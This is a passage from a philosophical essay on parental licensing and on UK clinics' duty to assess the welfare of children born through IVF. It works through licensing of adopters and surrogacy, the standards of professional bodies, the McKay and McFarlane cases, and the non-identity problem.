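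McLeod and Botterell are fairly certain that screening adopters alone is unjustified, partly because it encourages people to see adoptive families as second-best. They also think it would be unfair to license only adopters and fertility patients. But they do not conclude that everyone should need a licence, and they say they are unsure what system, if any, they would support.

### Three rights, and surrogacy

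A defender of current practice could still say that fertility patients exercise a right to reproduce and adopters do not. In *Can a Right to Reproduce Justify the Status Quo on Parental Licensing?*, Botterell and McLeod distinguish that right from the right to become a parent and the right to bodily autonomy. They accept the latter two but question whether anyone has a right to reproduce.

The table shows which would-be parents could appeal to each right if the state required them to get approval first.

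| Right | Conceiving through sex | IVF with the couple's own eggs and sperm | Surrogacy with donated eggs and sperm | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily autonomy | Yes, against forced contraception, sterilisation or abortion | No | No | No |
| Right to reproduce | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Right to become a parent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the three rights, only a right to reproduce would protect IVF patients and people who conceive through sex without also protecting adopters. If there is no such right, couple B are in the same position as adopters, because both have a right to become parents but neither can complain of interference with their bodies.

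In *Licensing Parents in International Contract Pregnancies*, Botterell and McLeod (2016) question the right to reproduce. They think the desire for a genetic child often comes from exaggerating how much genes matter to family resemblance, believing that an adopted child is not truly one's own, or assuming that parents love adopted children less. Without these mistakes, they say, the right has very little basis.

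This argument seems hasty, because we don't usually make a right depend on whether people have good reasons for using it. Plenty of people vote or marry for bad reasons. A couple could also know all about genetics, think highly of adoption and still want to have a child together. But Botterell and McLeod do identify something Jackson leaves vague. She defends couple B's decision to "have a child", and if that decision matters because it makes them parents, people who want to adopt can make the same claim.

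That paper is mainly about international surrogacy, in which a woman in one country carries a child for people in another. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body, was considering work that might lead to a convention on it. Its 1993 convention on adoption already requires the authorities to determine that would-be adopters are "eligible and suited to adopt". Botterell and McLeod argue that a surrogacy convention would need a similar rule, at least for people who will have no genetic tie to the child. They leave open whether everyone who uses a surrogate should need a licence.

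Natalie Gamble, a British solicitor who helps people become parents through surrogacy, had objected that such vetting is unfair because fertile people do not have to "jump through hoops". Jackson makes the same complaint, and Botterell and McLeod reply that it assumes what it needs to prove. Surrogacy resembles sex in some ways and adoption in others. A couple who use both donated eggs and donated sperm do not reproduce. The child would not exist without them, but that is also true of an IVF doctor, who does not reproduce either. Gamble has to explain why fairness requires the same rules for this couple as for couple A, rather than the same rules as for adopters.

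### Whether parents have a right to rear their biological children

Kianpour goes further than LaFollette or Botterell and McLeod by denying that anyone has a right to rear their biological child. He is arguing against the philosopher S. Matthew Liao, who thinks this is a human right because creating a child from one's own genetic material and then watching and guiding its growth is one of the activities that can make a human life good.

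Kianpour imagines a woman called Maria who gives up her newborn son for adoption. The adoptive parents let her see him every week. She does not decide where he lives, what he eats or when he goes to bed, but she can watch him grow and have some influence on him. Kianpour infers that Liao's argument supports only a right to a protected relationship with one's biological child, which need not include authority over the child's life.

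The example shows that a parent can keep something valuable without being in charge, but not that she keeps enough. Maria chose adoption, whereas a mother who lost her baby against her will after failing a licensing test might reasonably think an afternoon a week a poor substitute. Liao also thinks the right includes the power to stop other people from trying to become the child's main carers, which Maria has given up.

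Kianpour holds that only the child's interests can justify authority over a child. On this view, the burden of proof falls on those who want to leave parents alone, not on those who want regulation. But he does not say whether children are owed the best available parents or just good enough ones. If they are owed the best available, the state would have a reason to move a baby from decent parents to better ones, and few people who worry about couple A's seventh child would want that.

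Kianpour also wants the licence to do more than LaFollette did. LaFollette wanted to exclude only people who would abuse or neglect their children, and dismissed the fear that officials would reject applicants whose views they disliked. Kianpour thinks the special advantage of a licence is that it could keep children from being raised by strongly racist, sexist or homophobic parents. A hostile MercatorNet article, *Dystopia begins here*, called his denial of parents' rights "eyebrow-raising".

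The headline is exaggerated, but it is reasonable to worry that people will want to add to a test once one exists. Shields lists cases of states judging parents on a large scale, including the illegal adoption of babies taken from unmarried mothers in Britain and Ireland and the removal of Indigenous children in Australia and Canada. He does not rule out a licence, but he thinks the likelihood that officials would abuse or misapply it is a better objection than the right to parent. Hadsell similarly thinks there is probably no good objection in principle to licensing parents, and that what matters is whether it would protect children in practice.

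### Relaxing adoption instead

LaFollette's comparison with adoption would lose its force if agencies stopped investigating adopters so thoroughly. Altman recommends this in *A Right to Adopt and Parental Licensing* (*Arizona Law Review*, 2023), which argues that American law should recognise a right to adopt. This right would not entitle anyone to a child on demand, just as the right to marry does not entitle anyone to a spouse. But the standards for approval would be low, similar to those states now use to judge whether biological parents are fit.

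Altman lists reasons American agencies and states can reject people who want to adopt, or make adoption harder for them. Some are sensible, but others are hard to connect with a child's safety. The reasons include not having come to terms with infertility and having too few bedrooms. Social workers have questioned a visible rack of kitchen knives, and have been reluctant to place children with richer couples who they thought would expect too much of the children at school. Nobody has to satisfy a state agency on any of these points before conceiving.

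He rejects universal licensing for the same reasons he rejects aggressive adoption screening. Both let officials discriminate, and both keep many competent people from forming families. He also thinks both harm more children than they help. A licensing system would take many more children from competent parents than it would rescue from bad ones. Strict adoption rules leave children in institutions or long-term foster care by rejecting suitable adopters and discouraging others.

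That is a better reply to LaFollette than an appeal to parents' rights, because it rests on the welfare of children, as his own argument does. Its strength depends partly on how well officials can predict abuse. In adoption, it also depends on whether other adopters are available. If an older child has been in foster care for years and only one couple is interested, rejecting them over a bedroom requirement is a serious mistake. Infants are probably different, because someone else is likely to come forward if an agency rejects the first couple. Would-be adopters even pay for help finding a pregnant woman who plans to give up her baby.

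Even Altman would keep minimal background checks for adopters. He would therefore reduce the double standard without removing it, and he too needs to explain why adopters should be checked at all.

### Children who already exist

The most natural explanation for screening people who adopt but not people who conceive is that an adopted child already exists and someone is handing the child over. Parents who hire a nanny ask for references, and they would be to blame if they left their child with the first applicant. McLeod and Botterell consider whether a state with a child in its care is in the same position as those parents. They accept that this reasoning might justify screening people who adopt from public care, but in private and international adoptions the state where the adopters live usually never has custody of the child.

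They then suggest that the state may have a duty to ensure that parents are competent whenever it oversees a transfer of responsibility for a child. But they think such a duty would extend to every birth, since people should think at least as hard about acquiring responsibility for a child as about passing it on. This argument confuses the care people should take before becoming parents with the care a guardian should take before entrusting a child to someone else. Couple A should certainly think hard before having a baby, but nobody is entrusting a child to them, so there is no guardian who ought to check their competence.

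State custody therefore explains only some adoption screening. The fact that the child already exists explains more. An agency that turns down one couple can look for another, and the child may end up in a better home. The agency also has to choose somebody, so it needs a basis for choosing.

LaFollette can reply that couple A's baby also exists once it is born, and also needs another home if the couple is dangerous. Hadsell's complaint about American newborns supports him, since the state decides who a baby's legal parents are at birth as well as at adoption. But the agency is finding a home for a child who needs one, whereas the state would have to take couple A's baby from the woman who has just given birth to it. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before removing a newborn, but not to ignore the danger.

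Neither LaFollette's argument nor the comparison with adoption gives much support to section 13(5). When a clinic turns couple B away, it has no child to place with anyone else. If everyone needed a licence to bring up a child, couple B would need the same one as couple A, and the clinic would have no reason to do its own assessment.

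## The case that assistance justifies screening

Anyone who wants clinics to assess couple B, while nobody assesses couple A, must justify the difference by the medical help itself, and there are four main possible reasons. The state authorises fertility treatment and sometimes pays for it. Donors and surrogates may have claims of their own. An organised industry may affect society in ways that individual couples do not. And a doctor who helps to make a child may share responsibility for what happens to it.

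Everyone agrees that IVF differs from sex, but the difference justifies screening only if it is a reason to ask what sort of parents people will be. To support section 13(5), it must also explain why nobody has to ask this before tubal surgery.

### The state's permission and the state's money

The fact that IVF needs a state licence and sex does not doesn't justify screening couple B. The licence may seem to mean that the state vouches for their treatment and has to answer for the result. But IVF needs a licence only because Parliament required one in 1990, and Parliament can't use that requirement to justify a particular condition of the licence. Nor does licensing a business usually involve judging its customers. Councils license taxi drivers to protect passengers, and don't ask what the passengers will do when they arrive. Laboratory safety, consent and proper records are good reasons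 to license fertility clinics, and none of them depends on how couple B would bring up a child.

Public funding looks like a more promising justification for screening. In *Equity of access to assisted reproductive technology*, Pennings, de Wert and colleagues treat access to treatment as a question of justice, because being unable to have a child can severely damage a person's quality of life. Even so, a health service cannot pay for everything, and taxpayers might reasonably object to funding fertility treatment for a man who has injured his two existing children.

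That would be a reason to assess patients whose treatment is publicly funded. Couple B are paying the full cost of their IVF, and the clinic must assess them anyway. If they had tubal surgery on the NHS instead, taxpayers would pay and nobody would have to assess them. A rule based on public money would therefore require an assessment for the surgery but not for the IVF. Taxpayers also pay for couple A's maternity care, and nobody suggests that this entitles the state to approve the pregnancy.

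The state's involvement may even count against screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) points out in *Child-rearing ability and the provision of fertility services* (2017) that constitutional rights to have children protect Americans from the government but usually not from private doctors. Within the limits of discrimination law, a private clinic may turn a patient away for reasons that would not justify a government in doing so. Section 13(5) is a government requirement, so by that standard it needs a better justification than a clinic's own policy.

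### Donors and surrogates

Couple A can make a child by themselves, but people who use a donor or a surrogate involve somebody else, who may be hurt and may care what becomes of the child.

The World Medical Association (WMA), an international body of doctors' associations, adopted its *Statement on Assisted Reproductive Technologies* in 2006 and last revised it in 2024. The statement tells doctors to refuse treatment when they have compelling evidence that it would seriously harm the future child, a parent, a donor or a surrogate. It also calls for counselling before donation, independent legal advice for surrogates, and a limit on the number of children from any one donor, partly so that half-siblings don't unknowingly have children together. In New Zealand, an ethics committee applies guidelines from ACART, the government's advisory committee on assisted reproduction. The guidelines forbid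 people to use donation or surrogacy for "social or financial convenience or gain", and one of their aims is to reduce the risks to the offspring and everyone else involved.

Most of these protections have little to do with anyone's fitness as a parent. A woman who donates eggs needs to know the medical risks, whether or not the recipients would be good parents. A donor might agree to help only people who had passed some basic check, and a clinic that promised him this would owe him that check. But the duty would come from the promise, so a clinic that hadn't made one wouldn't owe it to him.

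Surrogates have a better claim, because a surrogate carries a child and then hands it over. Her position is something like that of the parents who hire a nanny, and she has good reason to find out who will be looking after the baby. *The surrogacy pathway*, government guidance for England and Wales, includes a stage at which the surrogate and the intended parents get to know each other before agreeing to anything, so she can make her own enquiries before conception. After the birth, a court considers the arrangement when the intended parents apply for a parental order, which transfers legal parenthood to them. A clinic might still discover something that the couple had hidden from the surrogate, so an assessment could be useful here in a way that it isn't for couple B.

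American practice roughly follows this distinction. According to ASRM, clinics there generally do psychological screening only when a third party is involved, and counselling has become routine for people who use a surrogate or donated eggs, sperm or embryos.

British law does not follow it. Couple B will use their own eggs and sperm and the woman will carry the child, so there is no donor or surrogate to protect, yet they are still assessed. But people can arrange surrogacy among family and friends or through informal online forums, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes in *Surrogacy law in the UK*. If the surrogate uses her own eggs, they may not need a clinic, and then nobody carries out an assessment under section 13(5).

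### Laing and Oderberg's objection to the whole practice

Jackson treats couple B's decision as their own business. Laing and Oderberg (2005), in *Artificial Reproduction, the 'Welfare Principle', and the Common Good*, reply that she overlooks the assisted reproduction industry. They begin with three people whom decisional privacy seems to protect. The Multiple Cloner wants to clone himself several hundred times. The Profligate Parent wants to impregnate hundreds of consenting fertile women. The Hybridiser wants to produce a part-human, part-animal creature.

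Few people would say these plans are nobody else's business. Yet Jackson's examples of patients a doctor could properly refuse are children and people who cannot give valid consent, and none of the three has to be a child or unable to consent. Laing and Oderberg conclude that some ways of making children are wrong even if everyone involved agrees to them.

Jackson could answer that deleting section 13(5) would leave intact the other legal provisions that ban cloning and hybrids. Laing and Oderberg reply that she would still have to justify those bans, and could do so only by appealing to children's welfare, human dignity or the common good. She could then no longer treat decisional privacy as decisive.

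Jackson could easily accept this. She already allows doctors to consider whether a technique is safe for the children it produces, and cloning would probably fail that test. More importantly, a ban on cloning applies to everyone, even a man who could show that he would be a devoted father to his clone. The Multiple Cloner and the Hybridiser therefore support restricting methods of reproduction, but not assessing the people who use a permitted one.

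The Profligate Parent is a worse example for Laing and Oderberg, because he doesn't need a clinic. He could carry out his whole plan through sex, and the state could no more stop him than it can stop couple A. If he is alarming, natural reproduction can be alarming too. They accept this but say that harms are no more acceptable because they also happen naturally. A sperm bank would make his plan much easier, but the remedy is a limit on children per donor, which a clinic can apply without asking couple B anything.

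Their main argument appeals to "systematicity", the idea that harm is worse when people build an institution that causes it. They cite the Nuremberg trials as evidence that the law takes this view. They imagine an Offspring Warehouse, whose owner regularly creates children to give them away for adoption. Ordinary adoption makes the best of a misfortune, such as the parents' death or illness, whereas the warehouse's owner would cause the misfortune on purpose.

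Laing and Oderberg object that the fertility industry treats embryos and sperm as products. Clinics store embryos in bulk, check their quality and destroy some of them, and sperm banks export their stock. They call this commodification, meaning that something becomes an object of trade which its owner may sell, alter, use or destroy. They also object to the deception of people conceived with donated sperm or eggs, which doctors have often taken part in and false official records have often supported. They think this wrongs people even if they never find out, just as a man is wronged if someone pretends to be his friend all his life.

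Organising a harmless activity can't make it wrong, as maternity wards show, though organisation can make an existing wrong worse. Laing and Oderberg therefore have to show that something is wrong with assisted reproduction apart from its being organised, and their objections do not all apply to the same treatments.

The objection to freezing and destroying embryos depends on the worth of an embryo's life, which people disagree about deeply, and has nothing to do with how the patients would treat a child. Deception about a donor is a serious complaint, but it applies only where there is a donor, and openness can remove much of it. People conceived with sperm or eggs given in Britain since April 2005 can learn the donor's identity at 18, and the WMA wants doctors to encourage families to tell their children. Laing and Oderberg rightly say that this came too late for thousands of people. They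 also fear that regulating a wrong makes it look acceptable, as regulating slavery did.

Laing and Oderberg have least to say against couple B, who use their own eggs and sperm and bring up the child themselves. They complain that the child will never know for certain that she does not have hundreds of siblings in freezers or around the world. But a child conceived through sex cannot be certain how many other children her father has either.

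Unlike the appeals to public money and to third parties, Laing and Oderberg's view explains why tubal surgery and IVF might be treated differently. Tubal surgery repairs a couple's fertility, and they then conceive by themselves. IVF leaves the blockage in place and produces a child by another route, with other people in control of the process. Laing and Oderberg call the surgery therapy and say that the objection from commodification does not apply to it. Their distinction is close to the one Parliament drew. If Laing and Oderberg are right, though, couple B should have the surgery and not IVF, whatever sort of parents the couple would be.

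Laing and Oderberg accept that conclusion. They object to artificial reproduction itself, and say that section 13(5) "already concedes too much" by treating it as basically acceptable. They agree with Jackson that the state should not judge who may reproduce, but they want it to judge how people reproduce, as it does when it bans incest however good the parents would be. They think a child of incest can complain about how she was conceived, even though she would not otherwise exist, and that a child conceived in a clinic can do the same.

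They oppose Jackson's plan to delete section 13(5) and keep the rest of the 1990 Act, but they would replace the whole framework with a much stricter one. A minister who used their argument to defend today's assessment would also have to explain why the clinics should stay open.

### The doctor's share of responsibility

A locksmith may ask for proof of address before opening someone's front door, because if the customer is a burglar, the locksmith will have helped with the burglary. Nobody questions people who let themselves in with a key, though they are just as likely to be burglars as people who have lost theirs. A fertility doctor can argue similarly that she may screen couple B because they are asking her to take part, whereas couple A have not asked for anyone's help. She need not think that infertile people make worse parents.

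In *The welfare of the child in medically assisted reproduction*, Pennings, de Wert and colleagues (2007) argue on behalf of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) that the doctor shares responsibility for the child's welfare because she contributes causally and intentionally to the child's conception.

The word "intentionally" matters because it excludes people who help cause a child to exist without aiming to. A cardiologist who saves a violent man's life helps to cause the existence of any children he has later, but she did not operate in order to produce them. *Ethics of withholding fertility services from prospective parents* quotes an ethicist, Campo-Engelstein, who observes that doctors don't judge people's fitness as parents in other areas of medicine. That is a fair warning against overconfidence, but doctors in those areas are rarely trying to bring a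 new person into the world.

Responsibility for a child doesn't mean insisting on a perfect childhood. Pennings and colleagues consider three standards:

- **Maximal welfare:** the doctor refuses if there are signs that the child's circumstances will be less than ideal.
- **Minimum threshold:** the doctor refuses only if the child's life would be so bad that it would be better never to have been born.
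- **Reasonable welfare:** the doctor helps if the child will have the abilities and opportunities that generally make a human life valuable.

They choose reasonable welfare as the standard. A doctor who expects the child to fall below it, for instance because of a high risk of serious harm, must refuse. If the child is likely to be well above it, she should help. In between, she may do either. She can also agree to treat on conditions, such as psychological support or a delay while the couple sort out their relationship.

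ASRM leaves more to the clinic. Staff may refuse treatment if they have well-grounded reasons to think patients could not give a child minimally adequate or safe care. The home would have to fall very far short of "good enough". Staff may also treat such patients, unless significant harm to the child is likely. ASRM wants a team to make the decision under written procedures, and says that disability is not a reason to refuse. A later opinion, *Access to fertility treatment irrespective of marital status, sexual orientation* (2021), rules out refusals based on marital status, sexual orientation or gender identity.

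The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional association and trade union, does not seem to have a current threshold of its own. Its *BMA core ethics guidance*, updated in June 2024, covers consent, mental capacity, children and confidentiality, but not assisted reproduction. British clinics must rely on the HFEA's Code instead.

| Body | When a doctor may refuse | When a doctor should not treat |
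|---|---|---|
| ESHRE, in the paper by Pennings and colleagues | The child's prospects are close to the standard of reasonable welfare | High risk of serious harm to the child |
| ASRM | Well-grounded reasons to expect less than minimally adequate or safe care | Significant harm to the child is likely |
| WMA | No separate threshold | Compelling evidence of serious harm to the child, a donor, a surrogate or a parent |
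| BMA | No threshold in its core guidance | No threshold in its core guidance |

ESHRE's position may change. On the page *Documents of the Task Force Ethics Law*, ESHRE asks readers to consider these papers in the context of their time and says it has begun to review them all. It lists two papers as being updated, but not this one.

These thresholds are fairly close to one another and to the HFEA's. The WMA's threshold is harder to apply than it looks, because the WMA also tells doctors not to withhold treatment for "nonclinical" reasons such as marital status. A conviction for assaulting a child is also nonclinical, but the WMA would presumably count it as evidence of serious harm.

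### Surgeons who never ask

If doctors share responsibility for the children they help to create, it is odd that surgeons unblock fallopian tubes without assessing whether their patients would be good parents. One could say that the surgeon contributes less, because the couple still have to conceive by themselves after the operation, whereas an IVF clinic creates the embryo and puts it in the womb.

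This is true, but it only reduces the surgeon's share. Suppose a man who has badly injured his children asks a surgeon to reverse his vasectomy and says he wants another child. The surgeon would be fooling himself to think the rest was not his concern. He is operating so that this man can become a father again, which would also be an IVF doctor's aim.

Pennings and colleagues accept the implication. They apply their requirements to every medical intervention that enables people to have children, and specifically mention hormone treatment and microsurgery to restore fertility after sterilisation. The comparison with tubal surgery therefore does not refute the argument from shared responsibility, but it does show that the argument cannot support a rule confined to licensed treatment, so either surgeons should screen patients more or IVF doctors should screen them less.

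### From one doctor's refusal to a duty on every clinic

*The Long-Term Safety of Medically Assisted Reproduction* notes that most people regard reproductive liberty as a freedom, not a claim on anyone's help. An unwilling doctor may therefore refuse couple B, but the couple's complaint is about Parliament.

A doctor's responsibility gives her a reason to be careful about what she does. ASRM takes that responsibility to support leaving doctors free to help or refuse, since they may reach different conclusions about whether they should help a patient. Jackson proposes leaving refusals to individual conscience, which would give a cautious doctor much of what she needs, if the law allowed it.

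ASRM and ESHRE both recognise a duty to refuse treatment in the worst cases. One could object that a duty which binds every doctor might as well be law, but this one applies when there is strong evidence of danger and doesn't require doctors to look for that evidence. Pennings and colleagues say that a doctor "is not a detective" and should presume that patients have the minimal ability to bring up a child, checking what they tell her only if she has reason to doubt it. She needs their consent before she contacts anyone outside the clinic, although she may refuse to treat them if they withhold it.

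A doctor who never asks questions will seldom have reason to doubt, which seems to me the best argument for asking everyone a few. The locksmith's customers accept the same. But a doctor already learns a good deal from an ordinary medical history. ASRM observes that it may reveal untreated psychiatric illness, drug abuse or domestic violence, even though American clinics do not systematically screen patients for their ability as parents.

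Shared responsibility therefore supports a rule of professional ethics, but it does not justify section 13(5). The rule allows a doctor to refuse when she has good evidence of serious danger to a child, and probably requires her to refuse when the risk is high. It covers IVF, donor insemination, drugs to induce ovulation, the reversal of sterilisation, and tubal surgery on a woman who wants to conceive. It does not cover an operation to stop heavy bleeding that happens to restore fertility, because the surgeon is not trying to produce a child. O'Donovan showed how hard it would be to write that distinction into a statute, but a surgeon can usually apply it because she knows why she is operating.

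Another reason for wanting the same rule everywhere is that a couple refused by one clinic can go to another. Pennings and colleagues suggest that a doctor who objects to a request may refer the patients to a colleague. They recognise that a referral may itself be a form of complicity, so they also suggest a website where patients could find out what each clinic offers. Either way, the first doctor doesn't provide the treatment, but the child may still be born. A duty on all clinics would close off that route, but its purpose would be to protect the child rather than the doctor's conscience. That justification depends on whether a refusal can protect a child who, if the refusal succeeds, will never exist.

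## Whether refusing treatment protects the child who would have been born

In a third hypothetical case, couple C's two children are in care because the couple seriously neglected them. The couple want IVF with their own eggs and sperm. A clinic looks into their history, concludes that they would probably neglect another child, and turns them down. No other clinic will treat them, and they never have another baby.

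It is hard to say which child the clinic has protected, though it is natural to say that it has protected one. Suppose the treatment would have given the couple a daughter, Anna. She might have had a miserable childhood, spent some years with foster parents, and grown into an adult who was glad to be alive. The refusal prevented the neglect by preventing Anna from being born, not by finding her a better home.

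The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem. It arises because the child a couple has depends on which egg meets which sperm. If they wait even a month, they will almost certainly have a different child, so neither refusing nor delaying the conception can give Anna a better life.

The law can protect children who do not yet exist, so Anna's lying in the future is not the difficulty. *Burying Best Interests of the Resulting Child*, by the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen (2012), borrows an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg in which a criminal hides a bomb in a kindergarten, set to explode six years later. It kills five-year-olds who had not yet been conceived when he planted it. A law against planting bombs protects those children, because they will exist whether or not he obeys it. Jackson therefore goes too far when she concludes that the welfare of children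 who do not yet exist is "none of the law's business". Her argument works only for children whose existence depends on the decision.

### The thin reading and the thick reading

Jackson's charge that section 13(5) is incoherent depends on two readings of it. On the "thin" reading, a clinic may refuse treatment for the child's sake only if the child's life would be worse than not existing. On the "thick" reading, the clinic judges what sort of parents the patients would be. In its 2001 Code, the HFEA took the thick reading and told clinics to consider the patients' commitment to bringing up a child, their ability to provide a stable and supportive home and look after the child in future, and any risk of harm.

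Jackson considers the thin reading more literal. The section asks about the welfare of the child who may be born, and that child's only alternative is no life at all. But on this reading, clinics could hardly ever refuse anyone. They might refuse to transfer an embryo whose condition would mean a short life of constant pain. *What is the harm in harmful conception?* (2014) argues that the interests of the people we might create give us good reason not to create lives that bad. Bad parents rarely make a child's whole life that bad, and couple C probably would not.

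The current Code sets a much higher bar for refusal than the 2001 Code, but it still follows the thick reading, because a child can suffer significant harm or neglect and still have a life well worth living.

Jackson relies on two cases to argue that the thick reading conflicts with what English judges say about being born. If it is practically always in a child's interests to be born, a clinic that considers those interests will get the same answer for every patient, and the duty to consider them is pointless.

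### McKay v Essex Area Health Authority

Mary McKay was born disabled in 1975 because her mother caught rubella while pregnant. The claim on her behalf was that the health authority and the doctor had negligently failed to tell her mother about the infection, and that her mother would have had an abortion if she had known. Lawyers call this a claim for "wrongful life", because the child complains that without the negligence she would not have been born.

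The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in 1982. Damages are supposed to put the claimant in the position she would have been in without the negligence, but without it Mary would not have been born. Lord Justice Ackner said that her life could not be compared with non-existence. Lord Justice Stephenson, as Jackson reads him, thought that living with a disability was almost always better than not living. Jackson prefers his view because courts have sometimes allowed doctors to let a very severely disabled newborn die, which is hard to justify if living is always better than not living.

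Both views make it hard for a clinic to claim that it is refusing couple C for Anna's sake. If Ackner was right, nobody can tell whether Anna would be better off not existing, and if Stephenson was right, she almost certainly would not be better off.

The two judges' views were closer than Jackson suggests. *'Wrongful Life'*, a briefing for the Queensland Parliament (Westcott, 2007), quotes Stephenson also asking how a judge could put a value on non-existence, and saying that the impossibility of assessing damages is a good reason not to try.

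He had other reasons too, which Justice Kirby listed in a similar case before the High Court of Australia in 2006. The defendants had caused Mary's birth but not her disabilities. A duty to end her life before birth would conflict with the sanctity of life. Doctors might face claims over trivial abnormalities, and children might sue their mothers for not having abortions. None of these problems arises when a clinic decides whether to treat couple C, and the clinic doesn't have to value Anna's existence in pounds.

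Some lawyers also question the claim that existence cannot be compared with non-existence. Stretton (2006), in *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James*, argues that the Australian judges were wrong to reject wrongful-life claims on that ground. An Australian appeal judge who dissented at an earlier stage pointed out that the law already makes this comparison in other contexts. Waxman (2018), in *The pre-conception welfare principle*, examines one such context, decisions about whether to continue treating severely ill children. Waxman finds the judges more objective, more open about their reasoning and more attentive to circumstances than the system that governs fertility clinics. The paper concludes that the welfare assessment is neither fair nor justified, which suggests that clinics may make the comparison badly even if it is possible.

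Parliament has not followed *McKay* consistently either. A 1976 statute ruled out wrongful-life claims by children born after it took effect, but a 1990 amendment allows a child to sue if she is born disabled because a clinic negligently chose the wrong embryo. She would not exist if the clinic had chosen properly, so English law sometimes lets people sue over a decision they owe their lives to. A child conceived through sex has no such claim if doctors negligently miss the same disease. The amendment creates another double standard, but it also makes section 13(5) look less out of line with the rest of the law than Jackson says.

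### McFarlane v Tayside Health Board

Jackson's second case began with a failed vasectomy. According to *Friday law report* (O'Hanlon, 1999), Mr McFarlane had the operation in October 1989 and learned by letter the following March that his sperm counts were negative. The couple stopped using contraception and had their fifth child in May 1992. In 1999 the House of Lords held that Mrs McFarlane could claim for the pain and inconvenience of the pregnancy and birth, but that the couple could not recover the cost of bringing up a healthy child.

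Lord Millett said that the law must treat the birth of a healthy baby as "a blessing, not a detriment". Jackson asks how this is consistent with legally requiring clinics to prevent some births for the sake of the children.

But Lord Millett meant a blessing to the parents. In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), a later case about a failed sterilisation, he described *McFarlane* as a decision about the incalculable blessings a healthy child brings to his or her parents. A judge could think that Anna would be a blessing to couple C and still expect them to treat her terribly.

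Some of the other judges in *McFarlane* gave reasons that did not depend on a child being a blessing. Lord Slynn said that a doctor who takes on a duty to prevent a pregnancy does not thereby become responsible for the cost of raising the child. Lord Bingham, looking back in *Rees*, thought the judges had also been reluctant to award large sums against a health service that was short of money. We can therefore infer very little from *McFarlane* about whether a clinic can refuse treatment for a child's sake.

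Jackson anticipates a different objection, that the children in both cases had already been born, and that a court can welcome an existing child without implying that people should have as many children as possible. She replies that conception is not always a blessing, but that the person thinking of conceiving should decide whether it is.

The judges in *Rees* would probably have had some sympathy with that. Lord Millett accepted that people may decide for themselves that parenthood is not worth the trouble, and Lord Bingham proposed a fixed award of £15,000 to a mother who had lost the chance to live as she had planned. But Jackson's reply relies on decisional privacy again. She needed the charge of incoherence to show that a child's welfare is a bad reason for overriding privacy, and she can't show that by appealing to privacy.

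### Cohen's argument

Cohen, in *Regulating Reproduction*, an article that shares its title with Jackson's book, makes a similar case without depending on what English judges have said about babies. He criticises the habit of defending reproductive laws by appealing to the "best interests of the resulting child". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A rule serves a child's interests only if she is better off with the rule than without it.
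2. If the rule changes whether, when or with whom her parents reproduce, she will never exist under it.
3. Never existing does not make her better off, unless her life would not have been worth living.
4. So, apart from those extreme cases, her interests cannot justify the rule.

Cohen argues that a state does not protect Anna from couple C's parenting by stopping them from conceiving her, because she would then never exist. He makes the same objection to laws against incest between adult siblings and to bans on fertility treatment for women over 50, when supporters defend them by appealing to the child's interests.

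Cohen recognises that some rules leave some children's identities unchanged. Suppose the state bans the sale of human eggs because it thinks the trade is bad for the resulting children. Jason's donor would give him the same egg for free, so he may have the same child with or without the ban, and the ban could benefit that child. Tony's donor will only sell her eggs, so the ban changes whether or with whom he has a child, and it can't benefit the child he would otherwise have had. If most people are like Tony, Cohen thinks, the ban burdens everyone for the sake of very few children.

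Fertility clinics can offer a better example than egg sales. If couple C already have a frozen embryo, the clinic could postpone the transfer until the couple have had help with their problems. The same embryo would become the same child, born a year later to better prepared parents. (Something similar may be possible with a digital mind whose design can be changed before anyone runs it.) The clinic could instead treat the couple at once and either arrange support for them or warn social workers in time for the birth.

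Section 13(5) allows all of this, since it requires a clinic only to take account of the child's welfare. The non-identity problem is therefore an objection to refusing couple C on Anna's behalf, but not to asking them questions in order to help her.

Bix (2012), in *When “Best Interests” Cannot Guide*, agrees with Cohen and concludes that people who defend their favourite policies by appealing to the child's best interests should find a different defence or change the policies. There are several other defences of refusing couple C.

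### Wronging a child whose life is worth living

An act can wrong someone without making them worse off. In an example from the philosopher James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saves his life, but the airline still wrongs him.

Some philosophers think the same can be true of creating a child. They hold that people owe a child a reasonable prospect of a decent life, with enough care, safety and education, and wrong her if they create her knowing that she won't have that prospect. Anna could be glad to be alive and still say that her parents were wrong to have her. If the clinic refuses couple C, it avoids helping to wrong Anna, though the refusal doesn't benefit her.

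Pennings and colleagues need an argument like this. The minimum threshold they reject matches Jackson's thin reading and would allow almost every patient treatment. The standard they choose, reasonable welfare, requires more than a life worth living, so a doctor who applies it may have to turn away patients whose child would be glad to have been born. She cannot claim to do this for that child's benefit, but she can argue that nobody should deliberately create a child who is likely to go without what every child is owed.

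This seems the best reply for someone who wants to refuse couple C, because it concerns what the couple would do to Anna. But it depends on setting a sensible threshold for a decent life. If a decent life required good schools and a bedroom of one's own, most people in history would have wronged their children by having them. Serious and lasting neglect is a much more plausible threshold.

The case for refusing treatment also depends on what would happen after the birth. If social workers would take Anna from the hospital and place her with good adoptive parents, she would probably have a decent life, and couple C would not be creating someone doomed to neglect. To refuse for her sake, the clinic would need to think that child protection would fail or that the removal itself would seriously harm her.

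Even if couple C would be acting wrongly, it doesn't follow that the state should stop them. Cohen rightly points out that lying is often immoral but mostly legal. But neglecting a child is already illegal, and a state that will punish the couple for neglect has at least some reason to prevent it.

### Better-off children

Another reply is based on how well things go overall and doesn't claim that anyone is wronged. Suppose couple C are both addicted to drugs. They could have Anna now, or get treatment first and conceive a different girl, Beth, two years later. Anna's life would be hard but worth living, and Beth's would be happy. It seems better for them to wait, although waiting would not benefit Anna. Philosophers call this kind of reason for waiting impersonal, because it doesn't depend on whether things go better for a particular person.

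Kimberly Mutcherson, one of Cohen's critics, reaches a similar result by drawing on the philosopher Christine Overall. On this view, it matters to a parent whether the child is her first or her second, not which egg and sperm it came from. A woman who waits until she can cope can then say she has done better by her first child.

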